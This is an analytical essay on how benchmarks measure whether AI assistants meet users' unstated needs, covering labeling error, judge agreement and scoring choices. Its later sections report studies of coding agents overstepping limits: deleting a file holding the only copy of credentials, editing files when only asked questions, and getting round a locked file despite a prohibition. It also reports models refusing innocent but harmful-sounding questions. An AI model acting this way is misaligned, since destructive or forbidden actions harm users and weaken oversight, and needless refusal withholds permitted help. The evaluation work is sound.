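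Running a language model 20 times would cost far less than paying 20 people. But every run would have the same knowledge and blind spots, so they may all identify a need that half of human readers would miss.

### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers usually turn several people's answers into one label by majority vote, which loses the difference between a need that everyone recovers and one that only a bare majority does. They could instead keep the share of people who recover the need as a graded label. Wadhwa and colleagues do something similar when they report the average obviousness rating rather than the majority's verdict, because they consider the judgment subjective. On that measure, the emojis in the dance caption have an obviousness score of one-third.

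In the ankle example, each need could count toward the explicit score in proportion to the share of readers who recovered it, and toward the implicit score in proportion to the share who didn't. Suppose a reply gives a remedy for the pain and says when to see a doctor, but covers nothing else. The table shows its scores with the original seven readers mentioning a doctor, and with 11 readers doing so, which is just within the margin of error:

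| | 7 of 20 mention a doctor | 11 of 20 mention a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit score, majority labels | 50% | 67% |
| Implicit score, majority labels | 33% | 0% |
| Explicit score, graded labels | 57% | 61% |
| Implicit score, graded labels | 25% | 18% |

With majority labels, four readers are enough to move the doctor from one class to the other, which lowers the same reply's implicit score from 33% to zero. With graded labels, the score drops by only 7 points.

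Graded labels require no extra work once several people have labelled each item, but they need more than a handful of annotators, because three can produce only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also don't suit every benchmark. LifeSim-Eval's simulated user has to know which needs to ask for, and a label of 35% doesn't settle whether it should ask for a doctor.

A share of 50% can also mean different things. The message may be ambiguous, the annotators may have understood the rule differently, or some may not have been paying attention. Having the same people label a sample again a few weeks later would help tell these apart. If many change their answers, the labels are noisy and more annotators would help. If each person repeats their earlier answer and they still disagree with one another, more annotators would only measure the disagreement more precisely, and the researchers should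 look at the rule or the message instead.

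## Computing separate scores and interpreting the gap

Once every checklist item has a label, computing the two scores is easy. In LifeSim-Eval, GPT-5 fulfilled 76.9% of the explicit intentions and 48.9% of the implicit ones, an *explicit–implicit gap* of 28 points. Leaving needs unstated may explain only part of this gap. Some of it may come from the way Duan and colleagues average the items, from mistakes by judges or labelers, or from implicit items that would be hard even if the user asked for them.

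### Recognition and completion

For *intent recognition*, a judge model compares all the guesses that the assistant made before its replies with the checklist. Each item gets a 1 if the guesses cover it and a 0 if they don't:

intent recognition = items that the guesses cover / items on the checklist

*Intent completion* ignores the guesses and looks at the replies:

intent completion = items that the replies fulfill / items on the checklist

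Duan and colleagues calculate both measures separately for the explicit and implicit items, then average over all scenarios, so each assistant gets four scores.

The two measures can differ. Suppose the assistant guesses that the runner with the twisted ankle wants pain relief and safer technique, and its replies cover both but also include balance exercises. It has recognized none of the implicit items, because it never guessed that the runner wants to prevent future injuries, but it has completed 100% of them. Wrong guesses don't lower the recognition score, so an assistant that guesses widely over 20 turns has an advantage on recognition.

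Here are the scores of six of the 14 assistants, in percent. All six assistants date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't reflect the state of the art in December 2026.

| Assistant | Recognition, explicit | Recognition, implicit | Completion, explicit | Completion, implicit | Completion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 52.2 | 76.9 | 48.9 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 73.0 | 46.5 | 26.5 |
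| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 73.5 | 50.8 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 80.6 | 59.3 | 75.8 | 58.2 | 17.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76.9 | 43.7 | 72.6 | 41.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 40.3 | 58.4 | 33.8 | 24.6 |

Most of the gap is already there at recognition. GPT-5 named 52.2% of the implicit items and completed 48.9%, so it seems to lose most of the others before it starts writing. (The averages don't show whether the items it completed are the ones it named.)

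A smaller gap doesn't mean a better assistant. Llama 3.1 8B has a smaller gap than GPT-5 only because it misses so many explicit requests. Dividing the scores instead of subtracting them reverses the ranking, since GPT-5's implicit score is 64% of its explicit score and Llama's is 58%. It is therefore best to publish both scores, not just the gap.

Extra reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2 more with implicit items (7.4 points) than with explicit ones (2.3 points). This is consistent with implicit needs taking more working out, but the same model drafted the checklists and may have an advantage at guessing what is on them.

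### Averaging by scenario or by item

Suppose one scenario has a single implicit item, which the assistant fulfills, and another has four, all of which it misses. Averaging the two scenarios' scores gives an implicit score of (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%. Pooling all five items gives 1/5, or 20%.

The choice can also change which assistant scores higher. A second assistant that misses the single item but fulfills three of the other four gets 37.5% by scenario, which is lower than the first assistant's score, and 60% pooled, which is much higher.

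Averaging by scenario gives every conversation equal weight, while pooling gives every need equal weight. Both are reasonable, but a benchmark should specify which it uses. LifeSim-Eval averages by scenario. The difference can't be as large there as in the example, because its labeling rules allow between one and three implicit items per scenario. Still, the only implicit item in a scenario counts three times as much as one of three. If the scenarios with only one implicit item are the simplest, averaging by scenario gives assistants slightly higher scores than pooling would.

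### Scores that require every item

*Implicit Intelligence*, the benchmark for agents on a simulated device, has two scores for the same list of criteria:

scenario pass rate = scenarios in which the agent meets every criterion / all scenarios

partial score = average share of criteria that the agent meets in a scenario

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models in the original paper, had a pass rate of 48.3% and a partial score of 72.7%. The small model Gemma 3n E4B scored 4.9% and 37.8%. On the benchmark's newer leaderboard, which the data company Labelbox dates March 10, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with high reasoning effort leads *Implicit Intelligence* with 53.2% and 75.3%. The margins of error on the pass rates are almost 7 points, so its lead over GPT-5.2-pro could be due to chance.

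The strict score makes sense when a single miss ruins the result. An agent that checks for backups and keeps the favorites but deletes a file somebody still needs has failed, even though it met two of the three requirements. But the strict score doesn't measure how close an agent came to passing.

The two scores together show that failures cluster within scenarios. A typical scenario has three to five criteria. If GPT-5.2-pro met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.727, it would pass only 0.727⁴, or 28%, of scenarios with four criteria. Its real pass rate is much higher, so it tends to either meet every criterion in a scenario or miss several.

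Neither score measures implicit needs alone, because the criteria include what the user asked for. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. There are four criteria:

- the colleague's AirPods are connected
- the podcast is still playing through them
- mono audio is on, so that each earbud plays the full sound
- the left–right balance is centered, so that both earbuds are equally loud

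The user more or less asked for the first two requirements. An agent that meets only those gets a partial score of 50% without noticing either of the unstated ones. Across 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio but only 11% also centered the balance.

TRUEBench, the benchmark of office tasks, has the same limitation because it combines explicit and implicit constraints into one verdict per response. None of the 31 models that Park and colleagues tested in 2025 passed 70% of the tasks, but the combined verdicts don't show how much the implicit constraints contributed to the failures.

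The share of items fulfilled is a safer measure for comparing the two classes than the strict rule applied to each class separately, because under the strict rule the gap depends on how many items each class has. Suppose an assistant has an 80% chance of fulfilling any item, explicit or implicit. In scenarios with two implicit items and three explicit ones, it would fulfill both implicit items 64% of the time (0.8²) but all three explicit items only 51% of the time (0.8³), so it would seem better at unstated needs than at stated ones.

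### How reliable the judges are on implicit items

LifeSim-Eval's judges are GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are also among the assistants they judge. Duan and colleagues compared them with three people on 150 simulations, and alpha was 0.77, 0.84 and 0.81, an average of 0.80.

This is good agreement, but it covers all of the benchmark's metrics together, including how natural and coherent the replies sound. There is no separate figure for implicit items, where alpha could be a lot lower. Two careful people might read the same conversation and disagree about whether the assistant helped a man "feel more in control of his health", which is harder to check than whether it gave a remedy for a sore ankle.

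Combining metrics can itself raise alpha. For example, two raters might mark items at random without reading them, each marking 95% of the easy items as met and 45% of an equal number of hard items. Within each group, they agree as often as chance predicts. But if a researcher pools the two groups, the raters agree on about 70% of the items, chance predicts 58%, and alpha is about 0.3. Alpha rises only because both raters mark fewer of the hard items as met. If Duan and colleagues pooled their metrics in this way, some of the 0.80 comes from the same effect.

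Judging errors that affect only one class of items can create a false gap between the scores. Suppose an assistant fulfills 60% of the explicit items and 60% of the implicit ones. If the judges make no mistakes on explicit items but overlook a fifth of the implicit needs it fulfills, its implicit score falls to 48%, 12 points below its explicit score.

The best evidence on this comes from ResearchRubrics, the benchmark for agents that write long research answers. Sharma and colleagues had nine experts grade 303 answers and compared their verdicts with those of three judge models. The F1 score, averaged over the possible verdicts, was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or unmet, and fell to 0.53 to 0.57 when the verdict could also be "partially". Most of the mismatches were on implicit criteria, but there are also many such criteria. Relative to category size, judges disagreed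 with people slightly more about references and about combining information from several sources than about implicit criteria. Implicit criteria don't seem to be unusually hard to judge in this benchmark, though a criterion about side effects is more concrete than many of LifeSim-Eval's emotional needs.

The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Including short examples raised agreement by 1 to 4 points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. LifeSim-Eval's items are short, but they were generated by a language model and have no examples, so adding examples would be an easy improvement.

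*Implicit Intelligence* reduces the problem by defining each criterion as a condition on the device's state, such as an audio balance between 0.45 and 0.55. The judge then mostly compares recorded values with the condition. The paper describes agreement between its judge and people as high but gives no figure.

### What wrong labels do to the gap

Let *E* be the share of truly explicit items that an assistant fulfills and *I* the share of truly implicit ones. Suppose that a share *a* of the items labeled explicit are really implicit, and a share *b* of the items labeled implicit are really explicit. If the mistakes are random, meaning that the mislabeled items are no easier or harder than others of their true class, then:

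measured explicit score = (1 − *a*) × *E* + *a* × *I*

measured implicit score = (1 − *b*) × *I* + *b* × *E*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (*E* − *I*)

Random labeling mistakes shrink the measured gap. If 15% of the labels in each set are wrong, the measured gap is 70% of the true gap, so a measured gap of 25 points means a true gap of 25 / 0.7, or about 36 points. If half the labels in each set are wrong, the labels are useless and the measured gap is zero.

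These are GPT-5's completion scores after a correction for different amounts of random error, with the same share wrong in both sets:

| Share of labels wrong | True explicit score | True implicit score | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.9% | 48.9% | 28 points |
| 10% | 80.4% | 45.4% | 35 points |
| 15% | 82.9% | 42.9% | 40 points |
| 25% | 90.9% | 34.9% | 56 points |

The scores limit this, because if more than about 31% of each set were wrong, GPT-5 would have to fulfill over 100% of the explicit items.

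*a* and *b* are the shares of wrong items in the explicit and implicit sets, not the rates at which the labeler makes mistakes. If the labeler is equally accurate on both classes, the smaller class ends up with the larger share of errors. Suppose there are 60 explicit and 40 implicit items, and the labeler gets 10% of each wrong. The explicit set then has 54 correct items and 4 wrong ones, so *a* is 7%. The implicit set has 36 correct items and 6 wrong ones, so *b* is 14%.

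Nobody has published *a* and *b* for LifeSim-Eval. To estimate them, researchers could take a sample from each set and have careful annotators label it again without seeing the old labels. The correction would be rough. If they checked 100 items from each set and found 15 mistakes in each, a measured gap of 25 points would correspond to a true gap between 31 and 42 points.

Random mistakes by the judges also shrink the gap. If a judge misjudges 10% of the fulfilled items and 10% of the unfulfilled items in both classes, the gap shrinks by another fifth.

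So far this is good news for anyone who believes in the gap, because correcting for random errors only makes it larger. But labeling mistakes may not be random. Suppose it makes no difference whether the user states a need, and half of the items in each class are easy (the assistant fulfills 80% of them) and half are hard (40%). With correct labels, both classes score 60%. Now suppose the labeler ignores what the user would say and calls 80% of the easy items explicit and 80% of the hard ones implicit:

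- explicit score: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%
- implicit score: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

The result is a gap of 24 points, close to the real ones, although leaving a need unstated has no effect at all.

This is a risk for LifeSim-Eval. Its labeling prompt describes implicit items as those that need "more reasoning effort to recognize". A model that follows this prompt will label hard-to-recognize items as implicit, so it is unsurprising that assistants then recognize fewer of them. The people who check the labels may correct some of this, but they can't correct it completely if they also think implicit means difficult.

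### Would the items be hard even if the user stated them?

Correct labels don't settle this question, because unstated needs may also be harder to meet. The most direct test is to state the need and see what happens. Wadhwa and colleagues came close to this when they pointed out each missed criterion and asked for a revision. The table shows how many criteria the responses to 200 writing tasks met before and after, for all three models they tested:

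| Source of the criteria | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the instruction | 77% → 90% | 79% → 90% | 76% → 88% |
| A model prompted for 30 criteria | 62% → 91% | 65% → 92% | 60% → 90% |
| EvalAgent's web search | 51% → 90% | 57% → 90% | 47% → 86% |
| People | 73% → 91% | 78% → 92% | 69% → 88% |

Before the revision, the three models, all from 2024, scored 22 to 29 points lower on the web criteria than on the stated ones. Afterwards the gap was 0 to 2 points. The web criteria were therefore not much harder to meet, and the models had missed them mainly because nobody had mentioned them.

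This is the strongest evidence that leaving a need unstated matters in itself, but it has some weaknesses. The models revised for one criterion at a time, so no single response met 90% of the criteria, and meeting 20 unstated criteria at once may well be harder. The stated criteria that the models missed the first time were probably unusually difficult, which limits how much that row could improve. The test also covers features of a text, such as structure and tone, and telling an assistant that a man wants reassurance might help less than telling it that an essay needs a summary.

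By word overlap, people's criteria were about as implicit as the list of 30 (0.81 and 0.82), yet GPT-4o met 78% of them without being told, almost as high a share as for the stated criteria. This is partly because some of the human lists only restate the instruction. But the size of the gap clearly depends on where the implicit criteria come from. An evaluator can widen it by collecting obscure advice from the web or narrow it by asking people what they care about.

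Obviousness explains the difference better than specific wording does, since GPT-4o failed more often on criteria that annotators found less obvious. Specific wording doesn't seem to explain it. Wadhwa and colleagues measured specificity by how rare a criterion's rarest word is, and people's criteria were the most specific, at 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the web criteria and 0.13 for the stated ones.

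LifeSim-Eval's results don't support another possible explanation for the gap, that assistants are bad at meeting emotional needs, which are common among the benchmark's implicit items. Duan and colleagues found that assistants did relatively well on implicit intentions in personal interactions, where emotional support matters most, and in child and elder care. This is only indirect evidence, because they sorted whole scenarios, not individual items.

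LifeSim-Eval could settle the question with a second run in which the simulated user asks for the implicit items directly. The gap would then split into two parts:

gap = (explicit score − implicit items when stated) + (implicit items when stated − implicit items when unstated)

Suppose GPT-5 fulfilled 67% of the implicit items when the user asked for them. Then about 10 points of the 28-point gap would come from the implicit items being harder, and 18 from the user not mentioning them.

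### A failure rate that depends on the number of items

Sharma and colleagues report that failures to meet implicit requirements and to synthesize information together make up 45–50% of all failures in ResearchRubrics. The research agents they tested in 2025, from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, scored between 57% and 68% overall. They attribute the low scores mainly to missed implicit context and weak reasoning about sources.

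But what they call a category's failure rate is its share of all the failures in a task:

failure rate = failed criteria in the category / all failed criteria in the task

The failure rate in ResearchRubrics is a category's share of all failed criteria, not the chance of failing a criterion in that category. Suppose a task has 12 implicit and 4 explicit criteria, and an agent fails a quarter of each. It fails three implicit criteria and one explicit one, so the failure rates are 75% and 25%, even though it is equally good at both. Implicit criteria are one of the two largest categories in ResearchRubrics, so they would have a high failure rate even if agents handled them as well as the other categories. One can't compute an explicit–implicit gap from these rates, because that requires dividing the number of failed criteria of each type by the total number of that type.

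Most of the implicit failures were also on criteria the experts considered nice to have but not essential. Leaving out a side effect can matter a lot, but many of these failures are closer to a lack of polish.

### Information the assistant couldn't see

An assistant can't infer a need if nothing in its input points to that need. LifeSim-Eval doesn't show the assistant the event that gives rise to the user's needs, and it provides only a predicted version of the user's profile. These predictions aren't very accurate. Assistants classified each of the user's preferences as high or low with between 57% and 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

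It wouldn't take many invisible needs to produce the whole gap. If 36% of the implicit items left no trace in anything GPT-5 could see, and it missed all of those, then it fulfilled 48.9 / 64, or about 76%, of the rest. That is practically the same as its explicit score. Nobody has counted how many of the items are like this, and it would be worth doing, because it needs only a sample of conversations and someone to look for the evidence. (Users who complain about a missed need work in the other direction, since they give it away.)

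Asking more questions doesn't seem to have helped much in recognizing what users left unsaid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended 51% of its replies with a question, compared with 17% for GPT-5, but recognized slightly fewer implicit intentions. These percentages don't measure whether the questions were useful, since a generic offer like "Would you like more tips?" also counts as a question.

Results from the long-horizon version of LifeSim-Eval suggest that missing information doesn't fully explain the gap between explicit and implicit scores. In this version, the earlier conversations contain the user's preferences, so the assistant has access to them. As the history grew, completion of explicit intentions stayed stable but completion of implicit ones declined, apparently because the assistants failed to find or use those preferences.

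The other result is from *Implicit Intelligence*, where experts checked that agents could discover every requirement. In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture. Most agents turn them on in the iPhone's settings, but the sound is coming from an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Agents could have found this out with a single action, but in scenarios of this kind they failed 73% of the time to check where the sound was playing.

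The newer leaderboard for *Implicit Intelligence* also shows how many steps each agent took on average. Among OpenAI's GPT-5 models at their standard settings, those that took more steps mostly passed more scenarios:

| Model | Steps per scenario | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.6 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.3 | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.5 | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.3 | 48.3% |
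| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 44.9% |

It seems that some models don't look around enough before they act, and that newer models aren't always better at this. Taking more steps may also be a result of success rather than its cause, because an agent that notices more requirements has more to do. Extra steps don't help every model. Gemma 3n E4B, for example, took 5.1 steps and passed 4.9% of the scenarios.

Higher reasoning effort made little difference here. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 1.5 points and GPT-5 lost 3.4. DeepSeek's larger gain on LifeSim-Eval may be due to a difference between the benchmarks. An assistant in a conversation has to infer the need from what it already knows, while an agent on a phone often has to look up information, for example by opening the calendar, and longer reasoning can't replace that step.

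### Longer responses cover more

A long reply can meet an unstated need by accident. An assistant that writes many paragraphs about ankles will probably mention balance exercises, whether or not it has thought about what the runner wants. A short reply usually answers only the question asked, so a limit on length should lower the implicit score more than the explicit one.

In ResearchRubrics, longer answers scored somewhat higher. The correlation between length and score was between 0.24 and 0.28 for the agents from Google and OpenAI, so length accounts for at most 8% of the variation in each agent's scores. Perplexity's agent had the lowest overall score and wrote about 1,800 words per answer, while the others averaged more than 6,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that longer answers may do better because they contain more useful information. They don't separate length's effect on implicit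 criteria from its effect on other criteria.

Length could matter more in LifeSim-Eval. The replies that Duan and colleagues print are only one to three sentences long, which leaves little room for anything the user didn't ask about. They could test this by limiting each assistant's replies to 50 words, then 200, then 500. If the gap nearly disappears at 500 words, the assistants were leaving things out to be brief, and a developer could fix much of the problem by letting them write more, though users might not like the longer replies.

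### Scenarios selected because models failed

*Implicit Intelligence* has the additional problem that its scenarios are revised and selected based on how models perform on them. One language model drafts a scenario and another attempts it. If the attempt succeeds, the drafting model has to change the scenario to make the next attempt fail, for example by adding a time limit or a side effect that breaks something later. This repeats until an attempt fails or the tries run out. After human review, a filter removes every scenario that either all or none of the leading models pass.

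This is a sensible way to find scenarios that separate good agents from bad ones, but it lowers the scores. Suppose five leading models each pass 850 of 1,000 candidate scenarios, and all five pass the same 700. The filter removes those 700. Each model passed 150 of the remaining 300, so its score falls from 85% to 50%, which happens to be close to the benchmark's actual best score. The filter would lower scores in the same way if the scenarios had nothing to do with unstated needs.

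The changes also make it unclear what the scenarios measure. If an agent already knew to check for backups, and the scenario became difficult only after the drafting model added a time limit, a failure may reflect the task's complexity more than the agent's ability to recognize unstated needs. Some requirements mainly test specialized knowledge. In one scenario, a phone in Kenya is set to Swahili, which Live Captions doesn't support, and the agent has to choose British English for the captions without changing the phone's language. Agents missed this kind of fallback in 88% of cases.

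The filter can also distort comparisons between models. It selected scenarios using failures by GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, so the benchmark contains a disproportionate number of scenarios that are hard for those models. Later models don't have this disadvantage, which may explain some of Claude Opus 4.6's 13-point lead over Opus 4.5 at the standard setting. Labelbox could estimate the effect by running both models on the candidates that the filter removed.

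## When the assistant infers a need the user does not have

Suppose the runner with the twisted ankle asks only what to do for the pain. An assistant could think of ten other things the runner might want, including when to see a doctor, how soon to jog again, how to prevent another sprain, how to lose weight and where to find a running club. The runner would like the first three but doesn't need the other seven.

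Reply A gives a remedy and a paragraph on each of the ten. Reply B gives a remedy, advice on when to see a doctor and an offer to help the runner with anything else.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit items met | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Implicit items met | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Extra topics that the runner wanted | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

A checklist produces only the first two rows, so A wins easily, although plenty of people in pain would prefer B. If the conversation continues, B can catch up once the runner answers, but A still loses no points for its seven useless paragraphs. When a list contains only needs that the user has, an assistant scores best by mentioning everything that might be on it.

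*Over-inference* is acting on an unstated need that the user doesn't have or doesn't want acted on. Even a fairly small penalty for over-inference would change the result here. If each useless paragraph subtracts a fraction *p* of the credit for a met need, A's implicit score is (3 − 7*p*) / 3, which falls below B's once *p* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

### Stored preferences in the wrong place

Many assistants now keep a memory of what each user likes. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when to use it. Each of ten simulated users has five preferences on record, such as a humorous tone, bold formatting or the nickname "Rambo". The model writes formal messages on the users' behalf, for example to a tax agent or a loan officer. Human annotators decided which preferences suit each message, and for the tax agent they accepted bold formatting but not jokes.

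| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable ones applied after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

A benchmark that reported only the first column would rank Gemini first and GPT-5.2 last, with all four models within 1.4 points of each other. In the second column, GPT-5.2 is the best and Gemini is by far the worst. In one example, a loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

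The warning was an instruction to include preferences that suit the task and leave out the others. It lowered Gemini's score on suitable preferences by about 4 points and removed most of its mistakes, so Gemini apparently can distinguish a loan officer from a friend but doesn't apply that distinction unless instructed to. More reasoning didn't help, because it increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences in the two model families that Yoon and colleagues tested with and without it.

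The preferences were already on record, so the models only had to infer whether they applied. Yoon and colleagues also left out borderline cases, which makes the labels more reliable but limits the benchmark to fairly obvious mistakes.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 test items. It counted three kinds of over-personalization: bringing up personal details that the question doesn't call for, agreeing with users when they are wrong, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Every model did worse with every memory system, by 26.2% to 61.1%.

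Part of this drop is automatic, because a model without memory has no details about the user to bring up. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on questions that had nothing to do with the user's interests. Comparing memory systems with each other is more informative. On the same questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.6 with a simple system that looks up past conversations and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate one. The systems returned memories even when none were relevant, and the models attended more to those memories than to the question.

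Better recall can come with more over-personalization. On a separate memory test, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.9 with a system called MemOS and 48.7 with simple lookup, but on *OP-Bench* it scored only 41.9 with MemOS and 56.0 with simple lookup. Another system, Mem0, did worse than simple lookup on both tests, so the trade-off isn't strict. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the memories, but this helped only partly and often made useful personalization worse.

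A benchmark can avoid rewarding assistants that always or never apply a stored preference by including cases where they should apply it and cases where they shouldn't. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses MemSyco-Bench, which has 300 cases of each kind.

### Agents that do more than they were asked

An unwanted paragraph wastes the reader's time, but an agent with access to files can do more harm. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of a company's database credentials. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted the backup.

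Their benchmark has 500 scenarios like this, in which the user asks for something harmless and the agent can finish the job without overstepping. The software around the model made a big difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as an "ask-to-continue" framework. OpenHands also had the highest rate of completed tasks, 74.8%, so its caution doesn't seem to have cost it much. (Its results for overstepping leave out runs that timed out, which may make it look a little better than it is.)

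Agents overstep less when the prompt states the limits of what the user has authorized. On 76 pairs of scenarios, the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated these limits, and overstepped in 17.1% of runs when it didn't. In the full benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the difference was 2.6 percentage points. A benchmark that states the limits in every prompt therefore tests whether agents follow them, but can't test whether agents infer limits the user left unstated.

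These failures are hard to classify as too much or too little inference. The agent that deletes the backup infers too much about what the user wants deleted and too little about what they want to keep. *Implicit Intelligence* would list "don't delete the only copy" as an implicit requirement, so some implicit items already penalize overreach.

Other cases depend on how one reads the user's words. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a language model continue 100 real coding sessions as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the agent had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail, and Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files.

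But "Why is this slow?" can be a polite way of asking someone to fix it. Kimi K3's reasoning for one of its edits included the line "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution". The agent had also written all of the code in the original sessions, so some of the real users might have welcomed the changes.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as an edit. A human annotator disagreed with the judge model on three of ten sampled sessions, and in all three the agent had changed only comments or documentation. If such changes don't count, the true rates may be only a little over half the reported ones. Lim and Neo counted them because their rule covers any edit.

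In another test, the agent needed to edit a locked file. The three models got around the lock, or tried to, in 87% to 94% of sessions. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did it, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 sessions.

There is less evidence on how often real users object. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for places where developers pushed back. The problems included misread intentions and actions that went too far. The overall rate has fallen over time, but violations of the developer's constraints make up a growing share. Pushback is a reasonable sign that an action was unwelcome, though it misses anything the developer didn't notice.

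### Negative criteria

ResearchRubrics has criteria with negative weights for factual mistakes, irrelevant tangents and similar faults. A criterion counts 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Sharma and colleagues calculate:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) for all criteria / sum of the positive weights

These invented criteria apply the formula to the two replies about the ankle:

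| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a remedy for the pain | +5 | yes | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | +4 | yes | yes |
| Says how soon to jog again | +2 | yes | no |
| Explains how to prevent another sprain | +2 | yes | no |
| Gives advice on losing weight | −3 | yes | no |
| Buries the remedy under unrelated tips | −2 | yes | no |

Without the last two rows, A scores 100% and B scores 9/13, or 69%. With them, A falls to 8/13, or 62%, and B stays at 69%.

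The main weakness is that people can penalize only the wrong guesses they anticipate. This list doesn't penalize a paragraph on running clubs, except through the vague last row. Writing the list also requires knowing the user, since another runner may have taken up jogging to lose weight. Experts can probably agree more easily that a statement is false than that a piece of advice is unwelcome. The negative criteria in ResearchRubrics also didn't remove the advantage of longer answers.

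Anyone designing a benchmark with separate explicit and implicit scores must also decide which score the negative items lower. If they lower only an overall score, the implicit score still rewards good guesses without penalizing unwelcome ones. It would make sense to deduct points for unwelcome guesses from the implicit score and points for violating the user's stated request from the explicit score.

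LifeSim-Eval could roughly measure guessing without new criteria by having its judge models also score each reply against the implicit items of a different user in a similar situation. If an assistant met 49% of the right user's items and 40% of the other user's, most of its implicit score would come from advice that suits anybody. Such advice may still be welcome, but it isn't evidence that the assistant understood this user.

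### Credit for asking

A clarifying question lets an assistant check a guess before acting on it. *π-BENCH* gives a focused question as much proactivity credit as meeting the need unprompted, and it scores the finished work separately. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for the work but 43.1% for proactivity, so it often waited for the user to supply what was missing. On legal handoffs, agents averaged 84.1% for the work and 38.1% for proactivity. They could draft the document but tended not to raise missing materials or follow-up steps.

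The proactivity score does not penalize wrong guesses or questions, although the effects of a wrong guess may show up in the checklist for the finished work. The paper reports the number of turns separately, as a measure of how much interaction the work took. Models with more turns tended to be less proactive, because users had to keep supplying information. But a turn in which the user answers a good question counts the same as one in which the user repeats a complaint.

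Whether to act, ask or do nothing should depend on how bad a wrong guess would be. Suppose that meeting a need is worth 1, a question costs 0.1 because it takes up the user's time, and acting on a need the user doesn't have costs *c*. If the chance that the user has the need is *q*, the expected values are:

- act: *q* − (1 − *q*) × *c*
- ask, then act if the user says yes: *q* − 0.1
- do nothing: 0

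| Result of a wrong guess | Cost *c* | Ask when *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted paragraph | 0.2 | 10–50% |
| A rewrite that the user has to undo | 1 | 10–90% |
| A deleted file | 10 | 10–99% |

The assistant should do nothing below these ranges and act above them. The numbers are made up, but they show why giving equal credit for acting and asking is too simple. An assistant that is 70% sure should include the paragraph without asking, but ask before deleting the file.

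LifeSim-Eval has a much cruder measure, the share of responses that end in a question, which ranged from 1.7% for gpt-oss 120B to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Duan and colleagues treat rare questions as a weakness, which is fair for users like the man at the gym, whose wish for low-impact exercise appeared nowhere in his profile. But the measure counts polite offers, misses questions in the middle of a response, and doesn't predict success with unstated needs very well. Gemma 3 27B ended 34.2% of its responses with a question and completed 39.3% of the implicit intentions, while gpt-oss 120B, which rarely ended with one, completed 42.6%. A better measure would count how often the user's answer changed what the assistant did next.

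A wrong guess also does less harm if the assistant drops it when corrected. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o mark responses that stuck to an earlier line of advice despite new information from the user. It marked 11.2% of GPT-5's responses and 64.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's. One user kept asking for a single tool to find and schedule training partners, and the assistant kept recommending the same combination of Google Forms and Airtable.

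Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied what happens when users correct a different wrong guess, that they mean harm. They tested 14 models on 398 questions that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, someone taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. The first replies met 10.5% to 37.6% of a checklist of what the user needed. This rose to between 25.2% and 72.1% when the question included the purpose, and to between 37.0% and 75.2% when the user explained it over a longer conversation. Some of the low first scores aren't the models' fault, since nobody could guess the marketing course from the question. Still, asking about the purpose would have served these users better than refusing.

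### What developers want assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both say in their published guidelines that their models should look beyond the literal request without taking over the user's decisions.

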